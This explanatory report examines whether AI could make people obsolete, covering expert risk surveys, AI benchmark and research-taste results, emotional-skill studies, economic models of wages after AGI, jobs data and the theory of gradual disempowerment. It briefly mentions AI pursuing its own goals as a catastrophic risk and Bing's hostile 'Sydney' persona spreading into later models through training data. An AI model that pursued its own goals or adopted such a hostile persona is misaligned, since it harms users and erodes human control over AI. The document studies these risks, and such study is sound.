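The experts also considered a future in which governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimate for AI pursuing its own goals then fell by about 8 percentage points to 9 per cent. The estimate was 11 per cent for concentrated power, and the same for inequality and unemployment. This could mean the experts see economic dangers as harder to fix than AI pursuing its own goals, but the gap is small, and different experts rated different risks. All 24 kinds of risk, including devalued effort and lost agency, remained at 5 per cent or more.

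These figures are weaker evidence about existential catastrophe than they seem. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to things like democracy. If a million workers each lost $50,000 a year, their losses would pass $100 billion in just over two years, but their country might recover completely. The five-year horizon is also too short to capture a process that could take twenty. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

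The experts judged that AI users and the wider public are the most exposed to these risks, and that developers and governments are mainly responsible for addressing them. Most of the people affected still have jobs, but one expert wrote that they already "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

The idea has begun to reach a wider audience under the name gradual disempowerment. In October 2026 CBS News ran *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*. The headline reflects only an editor's guess that most readers know the other scenarios and not this one, and people can fear for their jobs, or their children's, without having heard of any scenario.

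## Have machines surpassed people in thinking and in emotional skill?

On thinking, Scheutz (2025) wrote in *Are AI Machines Making Humans Obsolete?* that generative AI had overtaken people in many specialised domains but not yet in every domain. In July 2025 the best model scored 84 on a broad test of questions that combine text and images, compared with 88.6 for people, and an OpenAI system narrowly lost to one human in a programming contest in Tokyo.

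Mathematics has changed the most since then. The research group Epoch AI runs a set of very hard problems called FrontierMath. When it launched the hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had managed, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores on it no longer distinguish between strong models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the forum writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

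In November 2026 AI also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that was among the most famous open problems in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was on holiday when the news came. He gave one sentence in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) to what he then called a "claimed Lean proof", obtained via Anthropic's model Claude, and said he would get to it the following week. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

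ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a player picks up new skills in unfamiliar games, so a model's wide reading should help it less there than in mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100 per cent on it. On the 25 public games, it needed 64.1 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026).

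That article was mostly about how much early users disliked the model. The developer Theo Browne called it OpenAI's worst release ever, but conceded that it was an excellent reviewer that caught problems other models missed. OpenAI's engineers had reportedly gone back to a sister model for daily work. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly complained in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

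### Work that nobody can mark

Proofs and games have clear standards of success, but in much paid work, part of the job is deciding what would count as doing it well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily checked results and how it performs on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

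Their evidence comes partly from an experiment that all three helped to run. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an AI agent, which had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power and access to the open web. The researchers who had submitted the papers then graded what the agents wrote as they would grade a submission.

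The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers failed, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions much like those the human authors took. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and spent less than half their budget. AI reviewers criticised their drafts through dozens of rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing.

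Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the work and had their own way of answering the question, which may have made them harsher. A rerun of one question with a rival company's model had nearly all the same faults, so they probably aren't specific to one product. Still, the main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic has released better models since.

One of those newer models, Opus 5.5, did well on a related test. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems and asked them to choose experiments, read the results and choose again, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Opus 5.5 beat the best of at least two human experts on each problem. It matched their progress with less than half the compute (computing capacity), at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The efficiency estimate is uncertain, and the model could plausibly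 be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient as the experts.

Sherburn's result may differ so much from that of Kirgis and colleagues because someone else had already chosen the problem in Sherburn's study. Political science shows the same split. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. A forum writer, frmsaul (2026), says in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that machines can take over any task with a measurable score to improve, while people still have to decide which scores are worth improving.

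Choosing between research proposals is a small, testable part of that decision. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. They kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt confident after discussing their disagreements. They estimate that another human expert would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026). Two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

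The scores suggest that models have made little visible progress in this kind of judgement during more than a year of major progress in mathematics. They don't show that models are getting worse at it. With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the August model may have been close to guessing too.

The scoring is also a problem, because it treats whatever human experts prefer as the right answer. This problem is greater in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *IdeaTaste* gave models the research literature as of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, a proposal that no human pursued could be a bad idea or a better one, and the comparison counts it as a miss either way.

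People are still involved in most of the work inside the companies. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The figure does not measure how much human work went into each change, which could be a day's labour or one line of instructions. A company where one engineer steers fifty changes a day needs far fewer engineers for the same output.

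Smaller projects can need almost no human help. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), researchers asked an AI agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but a person had to intervene once, when it lost track of where it had stored some login details. The researchers thought this intervention was avoidable.

So some people still have an edge over machines in thinking, but not many do. The humans in these comparisons are experienced safety researchers and people who have published conference papers. Most adults would probably do no better than chance on the 92 pairs. If machines needed human help only in choosing research questions, step 2 of the argument would be false as written, because somebody would still be needed. But that need would give a few thousand researchers leverage over the companies that employ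 them, and would not help workers such as bank clerks.

### Four kinds of emotional skill

People use "emotional skill" to describe several things. For example, a nurse sees that a patient is frightened before an operation and finds words that calm him. She may also feel something for him, and she is a particular person who has stopped what she was doing to sit with him. A machine could match her at recognising fear and choosing words without feeling anything, and without its company meaning as much to him as hers does.

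Recognition is the easiest emotional skill to test. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five standard tests. In one question, a colleague steals Michael's idea and is praised for it, and the best of the four answers is for Michael to talk to his superior. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in the studies that first validated the tests. ChatGPT-4 then wrote new versions of the tests, and in a trial with 467 people these were about as hard as the originals.

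These were 2024 models, so today's are unlikely to be worse. But the tests favor machines in another way. A written question describes what happened and often how people reacted, whereas a nurse may have to notice that a patient is frightened even though he says he is fine. Knowing what Michael ought to do is also easier than doing it.

Researchers usually compare caring replies by showing people several answers to the same message and asking which seems kindest. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four experiments with 556 people. Participants read short accounts of someone's good or bad experience, with replies from an AI and from humans, and rated the AI's replies as more compassionate. They still did so when the human replies came from trained crisis-line responders, and when they were told which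 replies came from a machine.

Studies in medicine have found similar results. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies, 13 of which found AI significantly more empathic. The pooled advantage was roughly two points on a ten-point scale. All the comparisons used text, and the people judging were mostly not the patients concerned. Chatbots also never run short of time, unlike a doctor typing answers between appointments. That is a real advantage, but it is little evidence of how empathic the same doctor would seem in person.

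In the other large experiment, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), 6,282 people across nine studies described emotional situations of their own and received a reply. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a human had. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive and felt better after reading them. People who suspected that the supposed human had used AI gave lower ratings. When participants could choose, they tended to prefer a human for emotional engagement, even if it meant waiting.

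This is compatible with the finding that AI replies win even under an honest label, because the two experiments varied different things. Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared different texts, and the machine's text was good enough to win despite its label. Rubin and colleagues changed only the label, so they could measure how much it lowered ratings. Their participants were also judging replies to their own problems, whereas someone judging a reply to a stranger may care more about the wording and less about who sent it.

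The label mattered most for replies that stressed shared feeling and care, and less for those that mainly showed understanding. This suggests that its negative effect is not just prejudice that will fade as people get used to talking to machines. If participants doubted that a machine feels anything, they had a reason to disbelieve "I feel for you", but they could still accept an analysis of their trouble, which can be accurate whoever wrote it.

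None of these experiments show whether the machine feels anything. A system that learned from millions of human letters would write the same warm reply either way, and readers would rate it the same. A hospital buying the software can leave the question open because it is paying for calmer patients, but the patients themselves may not be able to ignore it.

The nurse's fourth quality, being someone whose care counts, does not depend on skill. When a man's mother dies, his sister's clumsy message matters to him because she sent it. Thousands of people in the same city could have written a better one long before any machine could, and that did not make her replaceable. In most paid emotional work, it matters less who provides the care. A caller to an insurance company doesn't know the agent and may never want to, and only some customers will pay extra to talk to a person.

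### Scoring higher and taking someone's place

Step 2 of the argument is that nobody needs people any more, and a test score can't establish that. A benchmark can easily include the hospital translator's discharge letters. It is harder to include her noticing that a nodding patient has understood nothing, her ability to walk to another ward, or the hospital's ability to hold her responsible for a mistake. A machine replaces her only when it can do enough of this, reliably and cheaply enough, for the hospital to stop calling her.

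People can also lose work to machines that have not surpassed them. An employer may replace someone with a machine that is worse at the job, such as an automated telephone line, if it costs a twentieth as much and customers put up with it. People can also keep their jobs when machines are better at the work. The evidence as of December 2026 falls well short of showing that people are obsolete in the strict sense.

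### An IQ of 1,000

In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) reduce the gap between people and machines to a single number, IQ. They write that humans remain competitors to an AI with an IQ of 200, but "become invisible" to one with an IQ of 1,000. They think that if AI ended humanity, it would probably do so by making people obsolete, replacing them gradually and without violence.

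An IQ score compares one person with other people. Test designers set the average at 100 and make every 15 points one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. An IQ of 200 would occur in about one person in 76 billion, roughly nine times the world's population. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, with odds of one in a number more than 780 digits long. No test could measure it, because a test has a limited number of questions and a machine that answers them all correctly can only get the top score.

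The scale also has no true zero, so a score of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 100, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. This undermines the phrase "a thousand times superior", which El Louadi and Ben Romdhane also use.

A single intelligence score makes some sense for humans because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. This is much less true of current models. GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 but did worse than chance at choosing between research proposals, and averaging the two results would mislead an employer about both abilities. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane concede near the end that IQ does not cover every form of intelligence, but their conclusion still depends on IQ.

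Even a sound measure of the gap would not establish El Louadi and Ben Romdhane's conclusion. A translator loses her work when the machine becomes good enough and cheap enough, and a thousandfold improvement after that changes nothing for her. People also have to be "invisible" to someone. If they are invisible to the machine, the danger is a system that ignores human interests, which is loss of control. If they are invisible to a hospital or government, the machine's IQ cannot explain why that institution would stop seeing them. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane write "We do not know" about how the replacement would happen.

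## Would an economy that does not need people still pay them?

Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, expected people to lose their place as the most important factor of production, as farm horses had lost theirs to tractors. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses were as strong as ever, but tractors ploughed fields for less money, and farmers stopped breeding horses once a horse's work was worth less than its feed.

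Leontief (1979) used horses to criticise a common measure of productivity, output divided by the number of workers. If tractors gradually replace a farm's horses while the harvest stays the same, output per horse rises until the last horse leaves. High output per worker therefore doesn't prove that an employer needs the workers.

In 1982, with American unemployment above 10 per cent, Leontief worried that it was climbing from one business cycle to the next. The blog Conversable Economist (2016) pointed out that the rate later fell to 5.5 per cent or lower several times. Technology displaced many workers and widened pay gaps, but it did not cause unemployment to rise steadily.

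The comparison between workers and the horses that tractors replaced leaves out two differences. First, a farmhand who lost his job to a tractor could move to a factory and later to an office, while a plough horse could do little except pull. This adaptability has protected people so far, but it would no longer help if machines could do everything. Second, unlike a horse, a person may own a house or a share of a pension fund and can vote for a tax on machines, so he might still have an income even if his wages collapsed.

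Economists often reply with comparative advantage, the principle associated with David Ricardo that a weaker producer can still gain from trade. Suppose that in an hour a machine can translate 100 discharge letters or read 50 X-rays, while a hospital translator with some medical training can translate 4 letters or read 1 X-ray. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to translate a letter, it could read half an X-ray, while she could read only a quarter of one in the time a letter takes her. If she spends an hour on letters, the machine can skip those 4 letters and read 2 X-rays instead, one more than she could have read in that hour.

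Comparative advantage does not determine how much she would earn. Her four letters an hour save the machine less than two and a half minutes, so if an hour of machine time costs $1, the hospital has no reason to pay her more than 4 cents an hour. *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) makes the same objection, that people can have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to buy enough food. Some horses probably kept a comparative advantage in some kind of work, but that work was worth less than their feed.

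A worker's pay depends on the price of machine time, which could be high. The economist Philip Trammell argues that employers might still hire people even if a robot could do a day's skilled work on a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because that kilowatt-hour would be very valuable and the owners of power plants could charge a great deal for it.

### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) tries to work out what that price would do to wages. He teaches at Yale and sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He assumes that AGI arrives, so that machines can do any kind of work if they have enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

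He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. Output can rise without limit only if the amount of this work does too, or if the value of each extra unit of it does. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and national defence. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy keeps growing, without its price rising excessively. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

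When he presented the paper at a conference, some economists wanted a word other than "bottleneck", which they use for a step that AI cannot yet do. Andrey Fradkin, who was there, describes the confusion in a podcast with Seth Benzell (Benzell and Fradkin, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*).

For each kind of work, Restrepo writes

X = L + Q/α

where X is the amount of work done, L is the amount people do, Q is the compute that machines spend on it, and α is the compute they need to match one unit of human work. Let a unit be an hour of the translator's work, and suppose a machine needs 5 units of compute to match it. Three hours of her time and 10 units of compute then produce 3 + 10/5 = 5 hours' worth of translation.

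In this model, AGI means that α is finite for every kind of work. A therapist's human touch might make α very large, but Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for it. In *Discussion*, their published comment on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this is true of some work, since people watch athletes partly because athletes are human, and no amount of compute changes that. They add that his main results may need only a weaker assumption, that machines can do enough kinds of work for output to grow without limit. Footballers could then remain irreplaceable even though the economy could grow without them.

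Restrepo's first result is that machines eventually take on all bottleneck work. Suppose people keep one such job, repairing power lines, while machines do everything else. Compute keeps growing but the number of repairers does not, so the rest of the economy waits longer for repairs and each repair becomes more valuable. A machine could do the repair with a finite amount of compute. At some point the repair is worth more than anything else that compute could produce, and firms start using machines for it. People may still repair lines alongside the machines.

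Restrepo argues that this is consistent with Ricardo, even though the machines do not leave the repairs to people and specialise in something else. When one trading partner is far larger than the other, the larger one can produce both goods and set their relative price. A few thousand human repairers cannot supply an economy that keeps doubling, so machines do repairs too.

Once machines do some of every kind of bottleneck work, a person's labour is worth the compute it saves. If each unit of compute adds A to output, and matching an hour of someone's work takes α units, the hour is worth A × α. People earn the most by doing the work that would take machines the most compute. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because people do it for less than A × α. At a higher wage, employers would buy the compute instead.

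In Lichtenberg (2026), *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, Restrepo calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work will never be automated. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because in his model the people who keep those jobs would not share in economic growth.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

The labour share is the part of national income paid for work. In Restrepo's limit it can be no larger than

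human compute / (AI compute + human compute)

where human compute is what machines would need to replicate everybody's work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the lower figure, 8 billion people come to 8 × 10²⁵. If AI systems have the same amount, the labour share is at most 50 per cent. If they have a hundred times as much, it is at most 1/101, or about 1 per cent.

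Each person's wage is the same in both cases, because it depends on A and on the compute needed to match that person, and neither has changed. The economy has grown about fiftyfold, and the owners of computing capacity have received the whole increase. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gets a milder result with partial automation. Over the range its calibration supports, AI raises wages but lowers labour's share of income, because output grows faster than pay.

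The percentages depend heavily on the estimate for the brain. At the upper estimate of 10¹⁸ operations a second for one brain, human compute is a hundred times larger than at the lower estimate, and the AI capacity that cut the labour share to 1 per cent would leave it at 50 per cent. Lichtenberg mistakenly gives 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined. Restrepo put the world's computing capacity at 10²¹, about 80,000 times less than the lower total for humanity, so the formula describes a distant limit and is little guide to wages next year. It also assumes that a machine needs as much compute as a brain to do the same job, when it might need far more or far less.

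### Could people always go back?

Restrepo also argues that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. Suppose 1 per cent of workers, with a representative mix of skills, move to a "no-AGI zone" and work exactly as people did before. They would produce 1 per cent of what the old economy produced. The rest of the economy would lose what they had been adding to output, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If they produced more in the zone than they had earned outside it, the move would raise total output. But Restrepo assumes that markets have already made every change that would do so. These workers must therefore have been earning at least 1 per cent of the old economy's output, which means that all workers together earn at least as much as the whole of that output.

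The result covers all workers together, so translators could lose most of their pay while electricians gained more than the translators lost. Fradkin called the idea that people could simply recreate their old economy "a ridiculous argument".

One objection is to Restrepo's assumption about markets. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes an economy in which workers who lose income buy less, but each firm bears only a fraction of the lost sales. Suppose replacing a worker saves a firm $10,000 but costs all firms together $15,000 in sales. If twenty firms share that loss equally, the firm that automates bears only $750 of it and goes ahead. With forty firms it would bear $375, so more competition gives each firm less reason to hold back. In such an economy a rearrangement could make everyone better off, and Restrepo's argument does not hold.

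Land and energy are a more serious problem for the argument, which works only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in the no-AGI zone would also need fields, water and power, and if data centres could outbid them for all of these, the zone could not produce what the old economy did. Restrepo accepts that his logic "breaks down" in this case. Benzell illustrates the problem with people who retreat to the forest and find that the machines have already taken the wood.

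Barnett shows how scarcity could lower wages. He writes output as

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ

where A is now the level of technology, L is labour from both people and machines, K is other capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. Let them be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If AGI multiplies labour and capital by a thousand while land and technology stay the same, output rises about 500-fold, but the wage halves. After a millionfold increase, the wage is a quarter of what it was. Each worker has the same amount of capital as before but much less land.

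Better technology could offset this, and in the first example it would only have to double A. Barnett thinks technology could keep wages rising for many years. He expects it to reach physical limits eventually, since growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If all workers were human, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because people would starve and labour would become scarce again. Machines that need less than a person to keep running remove that floor. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century.

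Those guesses depend on how tightly land limits production. Trammell notes that natural resources receive a small share of today's income, so he thinks an economy close to the present one could grow a good deal before scarcity mattered much. Restrepo adds that AI could help expand the supply of land and energy. The effect on rents is uncertain too. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) concludes that automation raises the rent on a fixed good such as land only when people end up spending less, in real terms, on the automated goods. For example, if translation becomes nearly free, rents rise if hospitals spend the savings on bigger buildings, but need not rise if hospitals order so much more translation that they spend as much on it as before.

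Restrepo also argues that even if land became scarcer, wages and rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". That may help a farmer who owns his land, but a crane driver who rents his flat would have to pay a higher rent out of a lower wage.

Barnett says that low wages need not mean poverty. In *Life after work* (2025), he, Besiroglu and Erdil, co-founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, argue that investment income could make most people richer even as wages collapse. This depends on what people own before wages collapse. Lichtenberg quotes Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, as saying that 40 per cent of Americans lack meaningful exposure to capital markets. They would have to rely on family, charity or the state, perhaps through a universal income or a public stake in compute, both mentioned by Restrepo.

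### Gradual or sudden

How fast workers lose their pay depends on what holds automation back. If compute is scarce, firms automate the least demanding tasks first. A translator might lose routine letters to machines one year and telephone calls some years later, which would give her time to move to interpreting at patients' bedsides. Her wage may fall gradually for a while as machines take over a task, but in this case total wages rise throughout.

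If compute is plentiful but firms lack the algorithms to automate some tasks, they automate each one as soon as somebody works out how. A worker may earn far more than before while her skill is still the only way to do something essential, but her pay drops suddenly once machines can do every task she can. Retraining then helps only if she can learn another skill that still pays.

Thompson and colleagues expect that automating some tasks will require more compute, while automating others will require better algorithms. They also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Annual improvement in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52 per cent around 2000 to 4 per cent between 2015 and 2018, although the chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They cite a 2024 estimate that, for image-recognition tasks machines could already do, employing people would remain cost-effective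 for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

One of their examples is now out of date. To show that more compute might not be enough, they cited ARC-AGI-2, which tests the ability to apply unfamiliar rules. The best AI scored 16 per cent, while people averaged 62 per cent. About a year later, GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3. That jump looks more like the sudden transition, at least for thinking, provided such models are cheap enough to run.

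### Compared with which past?

The most damaging criticism in the *Discussion* concerns the baseline of Restrepo's theorem, which compares a world with AGI to one in which no machine does any work. Thompson and colleagues say it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite research by David Autor and Thompson, which found that wages have tended to fall when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. They add that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to change how workers are paid, whereas Restrepo assumes that everyone receives the value of what they add.

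*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a bleaker model, in which the effect of automation on wages depends on how much machines can already do. Production combines many small tasks, and plenty of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises over time. At first this helps workers, because machines do plenty of the easy tasks and employers compete for people to do the rest. Later, so few tasks are left that workers are no longer scarce, and wages can fall even before machines can do everything.

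The figures below come from a simple case of their formula, with an elasticity of substitution (a measure of how well one task can stand in for another) of one half. The second and third rows assume three units of machinery per worker. A unit that can do a task does it as well as a worker would. Other technology stays the same throughout.

| | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
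| No machines | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Machines can do half the tasks | 3 | 2.25 | 75% |
| Machines can do every task | 4 | 1 | 25% |

Restrepo's theorem compares the bottom row with the top one, and it holds here because the wage is 1 in both. But today's economy resembles the middle row, where much of people's pay comes from being needed to do what machines cannot. In this example, full automation cuts their wage by more than half while output rises by a third. Adding machinery to the bottom row would raise output further but leave the wage at 1.

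The collapse depends on machines being able to do everything. Korinek and Suh find that wages could rise forever if there were always enough harder tasks that only people could do, or if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as priest and judge. Trammell accepts that wages could stagnate after full automation but disputes Korinek and Suh's estimate of how low they would settle. He argues that economic theory cannot determine that level, because it depends on details such as how much capital it takes to build a robot that can replace a person. If such robots remained expensive, people could still earn a lot.

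### What the jobs figures show

The most discussed recent figures come from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, an American research group. RAISE US is a nonprofit that aims to help workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall mostly to employers not hiring, rather than to layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners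 was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while the share across the whole economy hardly changed.

The researchers caution that high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, because employment in finance, information and business services began to fall in late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026). ChatGPT was released only at the end of that November, so it can't have caused much of the early decline. The trend line may also be too high. In slides for the *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*, Levanon (2026) of the Burning Glass Institute noted that the working-age population had stopped growing and that immigration policy was having a major effect on the labour market. With fewer potential workers, employment would fall short of its old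 trend even without automation. But he also wrote that AI was starting to eliminate office jobs.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of how people use Claude. After 2023, real wage growth fell by 6.7 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they found no detectable effect on employment. Wage growth fell by 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and did not change significantly for top earners. They estimated the lost income at $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 for each of the 5.8 million workers affected.

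Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement about jobs. The Burning Glass report compares white-collar work over time, so other changes since 2019 can affect the result. Edlich and Slok compare occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, which removes the effects of shocks common to both groups, including any effect of AI that reaches all the occupations. Their data end in 2025, and Claude is only one of the models that people use at work.

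Counting jobs also misses changes within them. Employers now ask for more skill in entry-level posts, according to data from the accounting firm PwC reported by Fortune (2026). An entry-level job can therefore still exist while a new graduate's chance of getting it falls. The same article reported underemployment among recent graduates at 42.5 per cent, meaning work that does not require their degree. Statistics can also miss gains, because official job categories are slow to include new kinds of work, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* notes.

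Even with better data on current pay, we could not settle whether an economy that did not need people would pay them. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for years while machines take over more and more tasks, and collapse only near the end. We therefore can't rule out their forecast from healthy pay in 2026 or confirm it from a bad year for graduates. Better evidence would be pay in occupations where machines have just learned the last task that employers needed a person for, especially if it covered workers who could not move to another trade.

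## Why might institutions stop serving people they do not need?

If wages collapsed, a government could tax the owners of the machines and pay everybody an income. But it would have to keep paying citizens whose work no longer brought in any revenue. Two theories published in 2025, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse, try to explain why it might stop.

The theory of gradual disempowerment comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which makes six claims and applies the theory to the economy, the state and culture.

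1. These three systems shape everyone's future, and at present they give people much of what they want. Nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. Two things keep the systems serving people: deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' own need for human work and thought.
3. As the systems need people less, both of these weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
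4. The systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one makes the others worse. A company that profits from a lax law can spend the profits on keeping it lax.
6. If all three drift together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and eventually perhaps the ability to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

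Most of the argument rests on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues call deliberate steering "explicit" and the influence people have because they are needed "implicit". Someone in a rich city can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. None of these people has to care about her. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP and pay for labour is about 60 per cent, so people are both the main customers and the main suppliers.

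| | Explicit steering | Implicit pull |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Boycotts, strikes, refusing to work in some industries | Firms need workers, and most customers live on wages |
| State | Elections, public consultations, lawsuits | The treasury needs taxpayers, the army needs soldiers, and officials can refuse orders |
| Culture | Teaching, criticism, moderating what appears online | Ideas need people to hold them, and an idea that ruins its believers tends to die out with them |

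The deliberate ways people steer institutions, such as striking and voting, often depend on those institutions needing them. A strike works because the employer needs the workers' labor. Voting also depends on need, even though a retired clerk's ballot counts as much as a surgeon's, because somebody has to make a defeated government leave. Today that takes officials who stop following its instructions and soldiers who won't fire on a crowd. If the government's drones and software obeyed it whatever the result, it could stay in power after losing.

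### From the port to parliament and back

In the country where four companies came to own most of the machines, the tax system may encourage ports to replace their crane drivers, since an employer pays social security contributions for a driver but not for software. The change can begin before the machines are ready. If everyone expects automation, ports stop training apprentices and teenagers choose other work, so there are fewer good drivers for the machines to compete with.

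People may not notice the early stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will first lose out to teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work can drift away from what people want even though a person still signs it.

As the treasury comes to depend on the four companies, ministers listen to them more carefully. The companies also have money for lobbying. The police use AI to watch for unrest, and Kulveit and colleagues think a sufficiently advanced system could predict and break up a protest before it put pressure on the government.

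Voters learn about this from news and entertainment that machines increasingly write. Kulveit and colleagues point out that most of the largest social media sites already belong to companies with heavy investments in advanced AI. They also argue that ideas could start to spread because machines reproduce them easily, whether or not the ideas benefit people. An early example they give, which did little harm, is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text became training data. Later models from other companies could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

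Each system could in principle correct the others. Parliament could tax the companies and support the crane drivers, but the drivers would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Parliament could also regulate what machines publish, which would give the government more control over what voters hear. It could hold more referendums, which would make the state more responsive to whatever the machines had persuaded people to believe. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden". They are right that each remedy relies more on an institution already under strain, but that doesn't show that the institution would fail the people who depend on it, and pensioners have depended on the state for generations.

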